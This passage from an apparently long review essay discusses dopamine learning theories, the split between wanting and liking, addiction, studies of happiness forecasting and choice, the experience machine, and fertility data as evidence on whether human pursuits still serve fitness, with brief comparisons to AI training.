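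In another test, Jeong and colleagues taught the mice that sugar came three seconds after a tone began, then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The standard model predicts a dip in dopamine at three seconds, when the sugar fails to arrive, but the experimenters found none. They also trained mice on two cues in sequence while suppressing dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. All of the mice learned, although the standard model predicted that they would learn nothing.

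However, the predictions of a temporal difference model depend on how it divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues concede that some unusual division might fit their data, but add that if theorists may choose any division they like, nobody can prove the theory wrong.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour, A, brought water 75% of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning between presentations. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but a different odour, C, always came before it. The mice given extra water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. The mice given odour C before the extra water kept up their licking after odour A, and their dopamine response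 to it fell much less.

The prediction-error formula can explain the difference through the value of waiting, which was 0 in the monkey example. If free juice raises that value to 4, the error when the light comes on is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 instead of 9, although the light predicts juice as well as before. If a second cue announces the free juice, much of the expectation attaches to that cue, so waiting gains less value. ANCCR, by contrast, predicted about the same response to odour A in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none reproduced their observations.

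They also addressed the complaint about convenient states by training small neural networks to predict reward, using only the prediction error as feedback. The networks learned to divide time similarly to the researchers' most successful hand-built model. This shows that a learner can develop suitable states by itself, although it doesn't establish that mice do.

*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, took these results to reaffirm the prediction-error account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature. Mice may come to treat odours A and C as equivalent because both precede water, and under ANCCR that would protect the response to A. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reported further evidence for the retrospective account in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of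 behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They paired a tone with sugar about every minute for some mice and about every ten minutes for others. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. A standard model can fit this with a learning rate ten times higher for the second group, but it does not explain the tenfold difference. ANCCR does, because it learns by looking back from each reward and scales what it learns to the time between rewards.

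The dispute is unresolved. If the retrospective theory is correct, brains learn by a rule rather unlike those used to train machines, which would weaken the comparison between a human lifetime and a training run. In both theories, dopamine is a signal by which animals learn which events matter, and it need not be pleasant.

### Pursuit without pleasure

Psychologists once suspected they had found the brain's pleasure centre. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area near the front of the brain, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, and they stopped when the experimenters disconnected the current. Schultz and colleagues note that pathways associated with dopamine neurons are among the best sites for this effect and that rats often choose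 the stimulation over food and sex.

Pressing a lever measures wanting, though, and the rats could not report whether they enjoyed the result. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, discusses a few later patients who could. Doctors gave them a button that stimulated sites near the striatum, a deep brain region involved in motivation and action. The patients pressed it almost continually, sometimes to the exclusion of everything else, but they showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly described an urge to press again. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it relies on a later reading of old case reports that researchers first took as evidence of pleasure.

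Experimenters measure liking in a rat by dripping a liquid into its mouth and watching its face. Sweet tastes make both rats and human infants lick their lips, and bitter tastes make rats gape. The rat doesn't have to seek out the liquid, so its reaction doesn't depend on how much it wants the taste.

In work they reviewed in 1998, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used this measure on rats after a toxin had destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant pathways. The rats would not eat on their own and would have starved with food available if the experimenters had not fed them by tube. But they still licked their lips as normal rats do when sugar solution reached their mouths, so they still liked the sugar even though they had lost their wanting.

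Brain stimulation can increase either wanting or liking without changing the other. *Liking versus Wanting* summarises findings by Berridge and Morten Kringelbach from the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. Stimulating one area makes an animal lick its lips more at its food without eating more, and suppressing the same area reduces these pleasure reactions without changing how much the animal eats. Stimulating a different area makes the animal eat more vigorously and work harder for food, with no change in its pleasure reactions.

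Robinson and Berridge showed in 2013 that an animal can want something it has only ever disliked. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, they would get a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, and when another appeared, a squirt of brine far saltier than the sea. The rats learned to shrink away from the salt lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while deficient.

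Everything the rats had experienced gave that lever a low V̂, and simple prediction-error learning would have kept them away until a fresh taste corrected it. Their brains must have combined a memory of what the lever led to with a signal of the body's present need. Genes supplied what the individual could not know, as Rayo and Robson's account of food and offspring would suggest. The wanting also worked well. It came before the liking and matched it, since salt-deprived rats do like salt when they get it.

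The next experiment made rats seek out something painful. Warlow and colleagues (2020) put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked them on contact. Ordinary rats touch such a rod once or twice and then avoid it. In some of the rats, a laser activated neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever they encountered the rod. These rats kept going back to touch it despite repeated shocks. When the experimenters paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued that reward and neglected the other. In a different task the stimulation strengthened fear, so it doesn't always make things attractive. The attraction to the rod is also easier to demonstrate than the absence of pleasure, because researchers have no facial measure of how much a rat likes a shock, though it's hard to see what the rats could have been enjoying.

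Treatment for Parkinson's disease has accidentally produced a human counterpart. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then begin to gamble or shop compulsively, often with no history of doing so, and many of them stop when the doctor lowers the dose. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour. They found at least one of these in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the rest, though the patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs. The survey supports the claim that dopamine drives pursuit in people, but it is weaker evidence about liking because it did not measure whether the gamblers enjoyed gambling.

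Together these experiments make a good case that the brain system that drives pursuit can operate without pleasure. *Liking versus Wanting* argues that this system produces goals, not just twitches and habits. Someone with a late-stage addiction may expect no enjoyment from the drug and still make elaborate plans to get it. If he can't inject it, he will snort it, which a habit of injecting would not explain. On this view, people acquire goals in two ways. They can imagine an outcome and find it appealing, or part of the reward system can create the goal directly. They can plan equally well for either kind of goal. The paper also gives a milder example, in which the writer takes a break to play a few games of solitaire, decides that this one is the last, and then finds himself playing another that he neither enjoys nor expects to enjoy.

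However, most of the evidence comes from extreme interventions. Experiments that remove nearly all of an animal's dopamine with a toxin, or aim a laser at its amygdala, show that wanting and liking can separate, but not how often they do in an undisturbed brain. The two networks normally interact, and in ordinary life people mostly want what they like. A hungry person wants soup and enjoys it, and if she doesn't, she orders something else next time. The solitaire player's game is a familiar example of wanting without liking, but he likes most of the other things he wants that day. Estimating the size of the ordinary gap requires studies of people's choices, including trials in which they give up social media.

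### Is addiction a hijacked proxy?

Outside the laboratory, the gap between wanting and liking seems widest in addiction. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effect on other neurons. According to the now-standard account, which John and colleagues adopt in their paper on proxy failure, such drugs hijack the dopamine signal.

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on that paper, Ainslie (2024) objects that this does not distinguish addiction from anything else people pursue. All choices go through the same reward process, and many ordinary pleasures, such as sex with contraception, also fail to serve fitness. He proposes to call a proxy a hijacker only if the preference it produces is temporary, and to define a goal as an objective that survives temporary preferences. If someone's preference for a drug were stable, only its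 eventual harm to fitness would distinguish it from a normal goal.

Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value rises steeply as it gets close, can make a preference temporary. A common formula for the present value of a reward is A/(1 + kD), where A is its size, D is the delay and k sets how steep the discounting is. For a hypothetical drinker with k = 0.1 per hour, an evening's drinking at 9 p.m. might have A = 6 and a clear head at 9 a.m. the next day A = 10.

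| Time of choice | Present value of drinking | Present value of a clear head |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 2.73 | 2.94 |
| 1 p.m. | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 9 p.m. | 6.00 | 4.55 |

At breakfast he sincerely intends to stay sober. At one o'clock he starts to value drinking more than staying sober, and he still prefers to drink that evening. The next morning he intends to stay sober again. If each hour of delay had cut value by the same proportion (exponential discounting), his ranking would never have changed. Ainslie describes a second mechanism, in which a drug or strong emotion arouses an appetite and temporarily makes something more rewarding. People seem not to plan fully for their future appetites, perhaps because thinking about an appetite can arouse it.

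This proposal is compatible with the research on wanting, since the surge could well be wanting that the dopamine system produces when the drinker walks past a bar. Ainslie adds a criterion for calling the surge a mistake, which brain recordings cannot supply, and his criterion is close to endorsed values. It also produces sensible results in easy cases. A woman who has wanted coffee every morning for forty years and is glad of it has not obviously been hijacked, even though caffeine is a drug.

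Harder cases suggest that duration can't be the only criterion. A patient might take a dopamine agonist for five years, gamble throughout without regret, and lose all interest within weeks of stopping the drug. His preference would have been stable for five years, but it would have depended entirely on a drug he took for his tremor. Most people would say that something had gone wrong well before he stopped taking it. If they are right, where a preference comes from matters as well as how long it lasts.

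The two sides also measure failure against different goals. The contented coffee drinker may be following a failed proxy if she is judged by fitness, but not if she is judged by the values she endorses. Ainslie thinks fitness is the wrong standard for a single life because selection is too slow to guide one. His example is a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, which may be a sign that selection is slowly correcting the hijacking.

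### Several decision systems in one brain

A theory of proxy failure should also explain why most people who try a drug, or keep a phone by the bed, do not let it take over their lives. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, suggest that the brain's main defence is having many proxies. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, contains separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. The striatum and the cortex learn more flexible goals on top of these, and people invent further ones when their existing goals meet an obstacle. These goals often conflict, and the striatum acts as a "parliament" that settles which of them controls behaviour. Each goal alone is a poor proxy for fitness, but a balance of them works better. On this account, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal.

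Their article is a short commentary and reports no new experiment, but other findings fit it. In the salt-starved rats, a system for one specific need overrode what they had learned about the lever. Rewards such as water also become less rewarding once the need for them is met, which allows other needs to guide behavior.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the systems go wrong separately. As a rough guide, imagine that a brain averages n proxies, that each has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

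σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Averaging ten proxies with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.1σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55σ², and adding more proxies cannot bring it below 0.5σ². A brain that arbitrates between goals does something more complicated than averaging, but a second proxy still helps little if it shares the first one's errors.

Dopamine is a plausible source of mistakes shared by several learning systems. The neurons that Schultz and colleagues describe responded similarly to one another and to different rewards, so systems that learn from them depend on a common signal. Evidence from Parkinson's patients also supports this, since one class of drug is associated with compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sex. Having separate systems probably protects a person well against a food that is too sweet, which affects one of them, but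 less well against a drug that alters the signal from which many of them learn.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend their argument to AI and recommend systems with a variety of objectives and ways of operating, so that intelligence is not concentrated in one place. The same condition applies there, since ten AI systems with different stated objectives would provide far fewer than ten independent checks if their developers had trained them all with the same faulty grader.

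## Studies of what people choose and what makes them happy

In ordinary life, too, people can pursue things that don't make them happier. Suppose a nurse leaves a job paying $80,000 for one that pays $140,000 but leaves her an hour and a half less sleep a night. A year later she is less happy than she would have been had she stayed. She may have expected the money to make her happier and been wrong. She may have known it wouldn't, and taken the job while wishing she could turn it down. Or she may have known it wouldn't and thought the job worthwhile anyway, because the money pays for her brother's care.

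A gap between choice and happiness can therefore come from a mistaken forecast, a desire the person disowns, or a considered preference for something other than happiness. If the nurse made a mistaken forecast, her salary was a failed proxy for happiness. If she acted on a desire she disowns, her salary was a failed proxy for what she values on reflection. If she had a considered preference, nothing failed, because she wasn't pursuing happiness alone. An observer who knows only her salary and her mood can't tell which explanation is right. So evidence that people get what they pursue without becoming happier doesn't by itself show that they pursue failed proxies.

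### Forecasts of happiness

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) looked for mistaken forecasts by comparing how happy people expected to be after an event with how happy people were who had been through it. One event was a tenure decision, which determines whether an assistant professor gets a permanent post. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 current assistant professors made forecasts, and 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had failed to get it reported how happy they were. Everyone used a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

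| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Up to 5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6 to 10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the reported difference was about 0.5. Roughly two-thirds of this error came from overestimating how bad being denied tenure would be. Their forecasts for the later years were about right.

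The reported difference of 0.5 was not statistically significant, but only seven people in the sample had failed to get tenure within the previous five years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The professors who would take failure hardest may also work hardest to avoid it, so those who fail may be unusually resilient. Gilbert and colleagues addressed this second problem by following the same people over time. They recruited 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 if she lost, but they reported 5.33, slightly above their level on election day. They had also come to think better of the winner, George Bush, although he had not yet taken office and they had not expected to change their minds.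 Gilbert and colleagues attribute such recoveries partly to a "psychological immune system", meaning mental habits, such as rationalisation, that soften bad news and that people forget to allow for.

Across these two studies and another on romantic break-ups, the average effect was a correlation of about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. This asymmetry counts against the idea that people chase things because they falsely believe those things will make them happy, since such people should be badly wrong about good events. Students without a partner predicted they would score 5.79 six months into a relationship, close to the 5.91 or 5.71 reported by students in relationships, depending on how long they had been in one. The results fit people who try too hard to avoid losses better than people who pursue things that won't make them happy. The two can look alike from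 outside, though, since an assistant professor who gives up her weekends may be pursuing tenure or trying to avoid failure.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the questions produced part of the error. Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and then predict how happy they will be "in general". Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing may take this to mean how she will feel about the loss. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general without mentioning politics, and she answers about her life as a whole.

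Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after Barack Obama's victory over John McCain in 2008. McCain's supporters predicted a happiness of about 3 on a nine-point scale, whether they were asked about their happiness in general or about the result. After the election, those who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, by a standardised difference of 1.44 (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large). Those who rated their happiness about the result had predicted it almost exactly, with a difference of 0.05. In a follow-up study, 99 other students answered the general question about a future election and then explained how they had understood it. At least three-quarters thought it was about the election.

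Clearer wording reduced the error but did not remove it. Among students whose exam grade was lower than they had expected, the gap between predicted and reported general happiness was 1.94 points with the usual wording and 0.63 points when two extra questions made the meaning clear. Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate was 0.80 for general questions asked some time after the event and 0.37 for delayed questions about the event itself, though the second estimate was uncertain enough that the true value could be zero.

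Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis had omitted many studies that contradicted it and miscoded some that it included. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remained after they made the exclusions and coding changes their critics wanted. They had acknowledged in the original paper that they did not directly test how long people expect feelings to last, so their criticism applies only partly to the tenure result.

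Even if Levine and colleagues are right, people may know how they will feel about an event and still decide badly. Suppose that thinking about a failed tenure case lowers a professor's happiness by 3 points, and that she thinks about it for 5% of her waking hours. Her average happiness while awake falls by 0.15 points. If she decides as though it would fall by 3 points all the time, she will give up far too much to avoid the failure, even though she predicted the feeling perfectly. Gilbert and colleagues argued similarly in 1998 that people forget how little they will think about an event later, and that this is a real feature of prediction, not an artefact. People who don't allow for habituation, which may be a useful feature of evolved happiness, would err further in the same direction.

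These studies show that people sometimes misjudge how strong a feeling will be, which is a milder failing than not knowing what they like. *Affective forecasting*, a research review by the Happier Lives Institute, reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. The studies don't show which figure people use when they decide, because participants made predictions and had nothing to choose. They also can't detect desires that people disown or preferences they have thought through.

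### Choosing against predicted happiness

If people choose one option while predicting that another would make them happier, a mistaken prediction about their happiness can't explain the choice. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for such choices among 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options, including two jobs like the nurse's, and asked participants which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time.

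Agreement varied considerably from one decision to another. The figures below cover Cornell students who answered both questions, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision | Answers disagreed | Most common disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 5% | Neither direction stood out |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 17% | Happier visiting, would save the money (12%) |
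| More sleep or more income | 24% | Happier with sleep, would take the income (23%) |
| Selective college or more sociable one | 25% | Happier at the sociable one, would pick the selective one (22%) |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% | Happier following the interest, would pick the career (35%) |

The differences between people's choices and their happiness predictions mostly run in one direction, whereas random error would push people in both directions about equally. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more often when choosing than when predicting which would make them happier. Asking the same people both questions may have encouraged some to give different answers. When separate groups answered each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage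 points, about two-thirds of the 10.8 points found when the same people answered both.

The 83% figure may also understate how many people would trade happiness for something else, since many were never offered a tempting enough trade. Benjamin and colleagues gave some Denver patients three versions of a choice between a high income and a life that would leave a legacy, varying the income each time. At each income, about 12% chose the option they predicted would make them less happy, but 22% did so at least once.

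To find out what people were trading happiness for, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices. The other aspects alone accounted for 21%, and all twelve together for 41%. The most important weights in the combined estimate were

choice ≈ 0.46 × happiness + 0.12 × purpose + 0.08 × control + 0.08 × family + 0.06 × status + smaller terms

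Control here means control over one's life, and family means the happiness of one's family. The students rated each aspect on a seven-point scale, with "no difference" in the middle and "definitely better" at either end. If a student thinks one job would probably make her happier, her rating is two points from the middle and adds 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 in favor of that job. If she thinks the other job is definitely better for purpose, control, family and status, each rating is three points from the middle. The four weights sum to 0.34, so these ratings add 3 × 0.34 = 1.02 in favor of the other job, which is slightly more. Happiness counts for several times as much as any other aspect, but a combination of others can outweigh it.

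Except in a few weighty decisions, the other aspects explain only a small part of the variation in choices that happiness doesn't explain. For the choice between an interest and a career, adding them raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%. Much of the remaining variation may be noise or may reflect factors missing from the list.

A student who chooses the career could be acting on a considered preference or giving in to a desire she would rather not act on. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked many participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases this differed from the option they said they would choose, so such desires may be fairly common. But purpose, control, family and status still helped to predict choices after the researchers excluded those cases, and they also helped to predict which option people wanted themselves to choose. The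 researchers also asked the students about any choices they had made against their predicted happiness. Only 7% called them mistakes, although 23% expected to regret them. Many students explained these choices by citing the happiness of family and friends or long-term goals such as a successful career.

Christopher Hsee and other psychologists interpret similar results differently. They argue that people give too much weight to things they can easily measure, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. If so, the nurse might stand by her choice only because she has reasoned badly, and her endorsement would not settle whether it was a mistake. Hsee would have a good case if she changed her mind after looking again at how little the money did for her brother. But if she understood that and still took the job, it's hard to see what error she would be making, unless one assumes that only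 happiness is worth choosing.

A more practical weakness is that all these choices were hypothetical, so respondents faced no actual temptation. Ainslie's account of temporary preferences implies that a drinker asked at breakfast will sincerely choose a clear head. The survey therefore probably undercounts pulls that people disown, and it provides little evidence about habits such as checking a phone, which people seldom choose from a list of options.

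### Leaving Facebook for a month

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied behaviour directly in a randomised trial before the 2018 US midterm elections. They list some earlier randomised studies of Facebook that were very small, including one in which 63 college students looked at either their profile or a mirror for three minutes, and another in which 86 students posted more updates for a week. For their own trial, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,844 users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly selected some of them to do it and checked that they had.

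Those who left Facebook spent less time online, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They also reported higher well-being and chose to use Facebook much less after the trial.

So users had demanded money to give up something that was, on average, making them less happy. After the four weeks, the amount they would accept for leaving fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. One would expect some fall if people had been too gloomy about life without Facebook and then corrected their forecast. But a user who had asked for $100 would still ask for $86. If she cared only about happiness and had learned that a month away made her happier, she should need no payment. Allcott and colleagues note that the later valuations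 still imply a substantial consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

The remaining $86 is compatible with all three explanations. She may not have learned that leaving made her happier, because she can't compare her month with the one she would otherwise have had. The researchers could make that comparison only because they had a control group. She may feel a pull back to the site that she would prefer not to feel. Or she may want to follow the news and her cousins' lives even if it puts her in a slightly worse mood. The drop in news knowledge suggests that people who left did lose something they might reasonably value.

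Her lower use after the trial doesn't settle the matter either, since she would cut back whether she had corrected a forecast or broken an unwanted habit. Offering to limit her future use would be a better test. If she had only changed her mind about Facebook, she could use it less without help. If she expects to act against her own wishes later, she has a reason to accept a limit she can't easily lift.

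*Liking versus Wanting* describes pulls that may come straight from the brain's reward system. *Goodhart’s Law inside the human mind*, an online essay, suggests that such pulls can also develop as people learn to regulate their feelings. A person who loses her job feels less in control and looks for a new one, so the feeling normally tracks something useful. But a slot machine or a phone can restore the feeling of control without restoring control itself. The essay quotes an account of machine gamblers who dislike winning because it interrupts their rhythm, including a woman who drove back to a casino to lose her last three nickels. The writer describes a milder version of this when checking Facebook.

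These are anecdotes and a hypothesis, but they make it harder to separate considered preferences from failed proxies. The Cornell students valued control over their lives apart from any happiness it would bring, and that may well be a considered preference. But someone who wants control and gets only the feeling of it from her phone is still pursuing a failed proxy, in this case for control rather than happiness.

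### The experience machine

People answering questions about real jobs and apps can always mispredict what will make them happy. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick ruled out this error by imagining a machine that guarantees happiness to anyone who connects to it, by supplying whatever experiences she would like best. If she believes the guarantee and still refuses, she seems to want something besides happiness. For example, she might want to have friends, and not just the experience of having them. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such thought experiments concern extreme situations and a broader idea of happiness than surveys measure. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of how often people give up happiness for other things in daily life.

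She might also refuse because she is attached to the life she already has. Felipe De Brigard's reversed version of the thought experiment can test for this. People imagine that they have been living in a machine all along and can now leave. Someone who refused Nozick's offer because she cares about reality should want to leave, whereas someone who refused out of attachment to her familiar life should want to stay. Both would have refused Nozick's offer, so refusal alone can't establish that people value reality.

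The same doubt applies to two questions that Benjamin and colleagues tried out on some of the Cornell students. The first compared being born in 1950 with being born in 1990. Most students chose 1990 and expected to be happier if born then, but more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the other way round. The second compared worlds with and without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Significantly more students chose the freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than the reverse. In both cases, one option was roughly the life the students already had. Their median age was 21, so most of them must have been born around 1990, and they had grown up with those freedoms. Their choices may therefore reflect a preference for the familiar, although they look like considered preferences for something other than happiness. Asking people born in 1950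 the first question would test this, as De Brigard's reversal did.

Attachment to a familiar life may be a considered preference rather than a bias, though. A woman who learns that her children exist only inside the machine might stay for their sake, and she might stand by that decision after thinking about it for a year. She would prefer those particular people to contact with reality. Someone who cared only about happiness might also stay, if life in the machine was pleasant. A decision to stay is therefore evidence against a strong preference for reality, but it doesn't show that people want only happiness.

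## Population data on how far human behaviour serves fitness

Effects on inclusive fitness are easier to measure than effects on happiness, because governments count births, while researchers studying happiness depend on what people say about their feelings. Birth counts omit what people do for their relatives' children, and they don't show whether a child will go on to have children. They are still the best large-scale evidence on whether the things people pursue lead to more copies of their genes.

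### Fertility and contraception

Demographers summarise births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at a given year's birth rates for each age. *World Fertility 2024* (UN DESA, 2025) puts the global rate at 2.2 in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 to replace itself. The rate was below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, and 68% of the world's people live in those 131. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine it was below 1.

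These figures come from the 2024 edition of the UN's population estimates, which is still the latest because budget cuts have delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The true rate may already be lower. The UN projected 2.23 for 2026, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculated from newer birth registrations that it could be no higher than 2.19, as Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, because more children die young in some countries and sex ratios vary. If they are right, humanity is now just below replacement, though they acknowledge that the gap is small enough to be a measurement error. UN estimates can lag behind national data. For the Philippines, a UN report gives a rate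 of 1.9 for 2026, although a national survey had already found 1.7 in 2025, according to the news report *UN agency* (2026).

The rate also dips when women postpone births, even if they eventually have as many children as their mothers did. But postponement can't explain most of the decline, because the rate had fallen below 2.1 in 72 countries and areas by 1994 and has stayed there for a generation in most of them.

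Contraception is the standard example of people pursuing a proxy for fitness in a way that doesn't serve fitness. A couple who have sex twice a week for twenty years and raise two children will have had sex about 2,000 times. Nearly every time, they satisfied a drive that evolved because it led to offspring, while deliberately preventing pregnancy. They understand how sex leads to babies and use that knowledge to avoid having them. This makes contraception a clearer example than overeating, where a person might not know what the food is doing to her. Contraception is also very common, and UN DESA (2025), in a policy brief on family planning, counts 871 million users of modern methods in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994.

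The example of contraception needs some qualification, because contraception can help a family's fitness if it delays a first birth from sixteen to twenty-four or spaces births so that more children survive. Contraception also gives people a way to have fewer children, but they must want fewer. In Europe and North America, fertility began to fall in the nineteenth century, long before the pill. According to UN DESA, such declines happen because large families stop being economically advantageous as economies industrialise and because new ideas about family size spread.

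Economists were still arguing about the causes of falling fertility in 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that the part of fertility change common across countries peaked in 1978 and has fallen since. They argue that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern, because the recent fall in fertility has been largest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that included their abstract, replied that the 1978 peak does suggest birth control, with a delay because contraceptives are harder to obtain in practice than superficial accounts imply.

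If birth control is the main cause, people's desires used to lead to offspring mostly through the sex drive, and technology broke that link. If costs matter more, people are weighing children against other things they want and often choosing the other things. Either way, people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want and remain childless more often than they intended, according to UN DESA. For people who want more children than they have, having them would serve both their endorsed values and their fitness, but their behaviour does not achieve this.

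### Does status still lead to children?

Fertility rates describe the outcome for whole populations. Researchers test whether a particular proxy still tracks fitness by comparing people who have more of it with people who have less. Status is the proxy they have studied most.

In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 statistical results on men in 33 nonindustrial societies. They measured status by wealth, hunting ability, political influence or physical strength, and reproductive success by measures such as fertility and the number of surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, so status accounted for only about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. The link was considerably weaker than in other primates, and foragers did not differ significantly from farmers or herders. A small advantage can still have large effects if it persists for thousands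 of generations.

*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* studies the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia. It distinguishes dominance, the ability to win a fight, from prestige, the respect a man earns through skill or character. Men with more of either had more affairs and, for their age, more children within marriage. The children of prestigious men were also less likely to die. Marriage seems to have been the strongest link between status and fitness, because prestigious men married women who began having children earlier. These are correlations, and good health could make a man both respected and fertile. Prestige now also depends partly on skill at dealing with markets and towns, so the proxy can come to depend on new activities and still correlate with having more children.

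The link between men's status and their number of children is much less clear in industrial societies, where several studies have found that high-status men have no more children than others, or fewer. *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) tested whether contraception was hiding a remaining link. Pérusse used men's sexual activity to estimate their potential fertility, roughly the number of conceptions they would have caused without birth control. Status did not correlate with men's actual number of children, but it accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have considerably more children if it were not for contraception and monogamy.

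A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose that each act of unprotected sex has a 3% chance of leading to conception and that a woman can conceive once in a year. A man who has sex 100 times with one partner can expect

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95 conceptions

If he has sex ten times with each of ten partners, he can expect

10 × (1 − 0.97^10) ≈ 2.6 conceptions

A man whose status brings him more partners would therefore father more children even if he had no more sex than other men. Contraception reduces both figures to nearly zero.

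Pérusse's result fits the view that men still successfully pursue what used to produce offspring, even though it no longer does. However, 62% was the highest figure he obtained, and his measure depends on men's own accounts of their sex lives. It also assumes that people would behave the same way without contraception, though women who risked pregnancy each time they had sex would presumably choose partners differently. Later research often makes the same assumption. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that studies of industrial populations often count sexual partners instead of children, assuming that the two went together in the past.

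### Could fewer children mean more descendants?

Having two children instead of four may serve a couple's fitness if the two do well enough to leave more grandchildren than the four would have. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes why parents in a modern economy might gain more by concentrating their efforts on fewer children. Children no longer help to produce the family's food, relatives live too far away to help with childcare, and a good job requires a long education. Children are also less likely to die from causes their parents can't control, so money spent on each child is less likely to be wasted. Many evolutionary demographers have suggested that these conditions could make low fertility adaptive.

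The benefit would have to be large. A couple whose four children have 1.8 children each has 7.2 grandchildren. A couple with two children would need each child to have 3.6 to match that.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson used Swedish records to test whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run. The records covered about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants, four generations in all. Descendants of people with fewer children did better socially and economically, especially when the family was already well off, but they did not have more children themselves. The people who had the most children also had the most descendants in later generations, so having fewer children improved descendants' social success but reduced fitness.

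This is the most direct evidence that low fertility in a rich country lowers fitness, because it tracks descendants instead of guessing how many there will be. It doesn't rule out that low fertility could raise fitness in conditions that twentieth-century Sweden never faced, such as a famine that only wealthy families survive. There is also less evidence from other rich countries than one might expect. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* observes that behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects reproduction, long assumed that people in industrial societies were unlikely to be maximising fitness, which may partly explain why they studied these societies so little.

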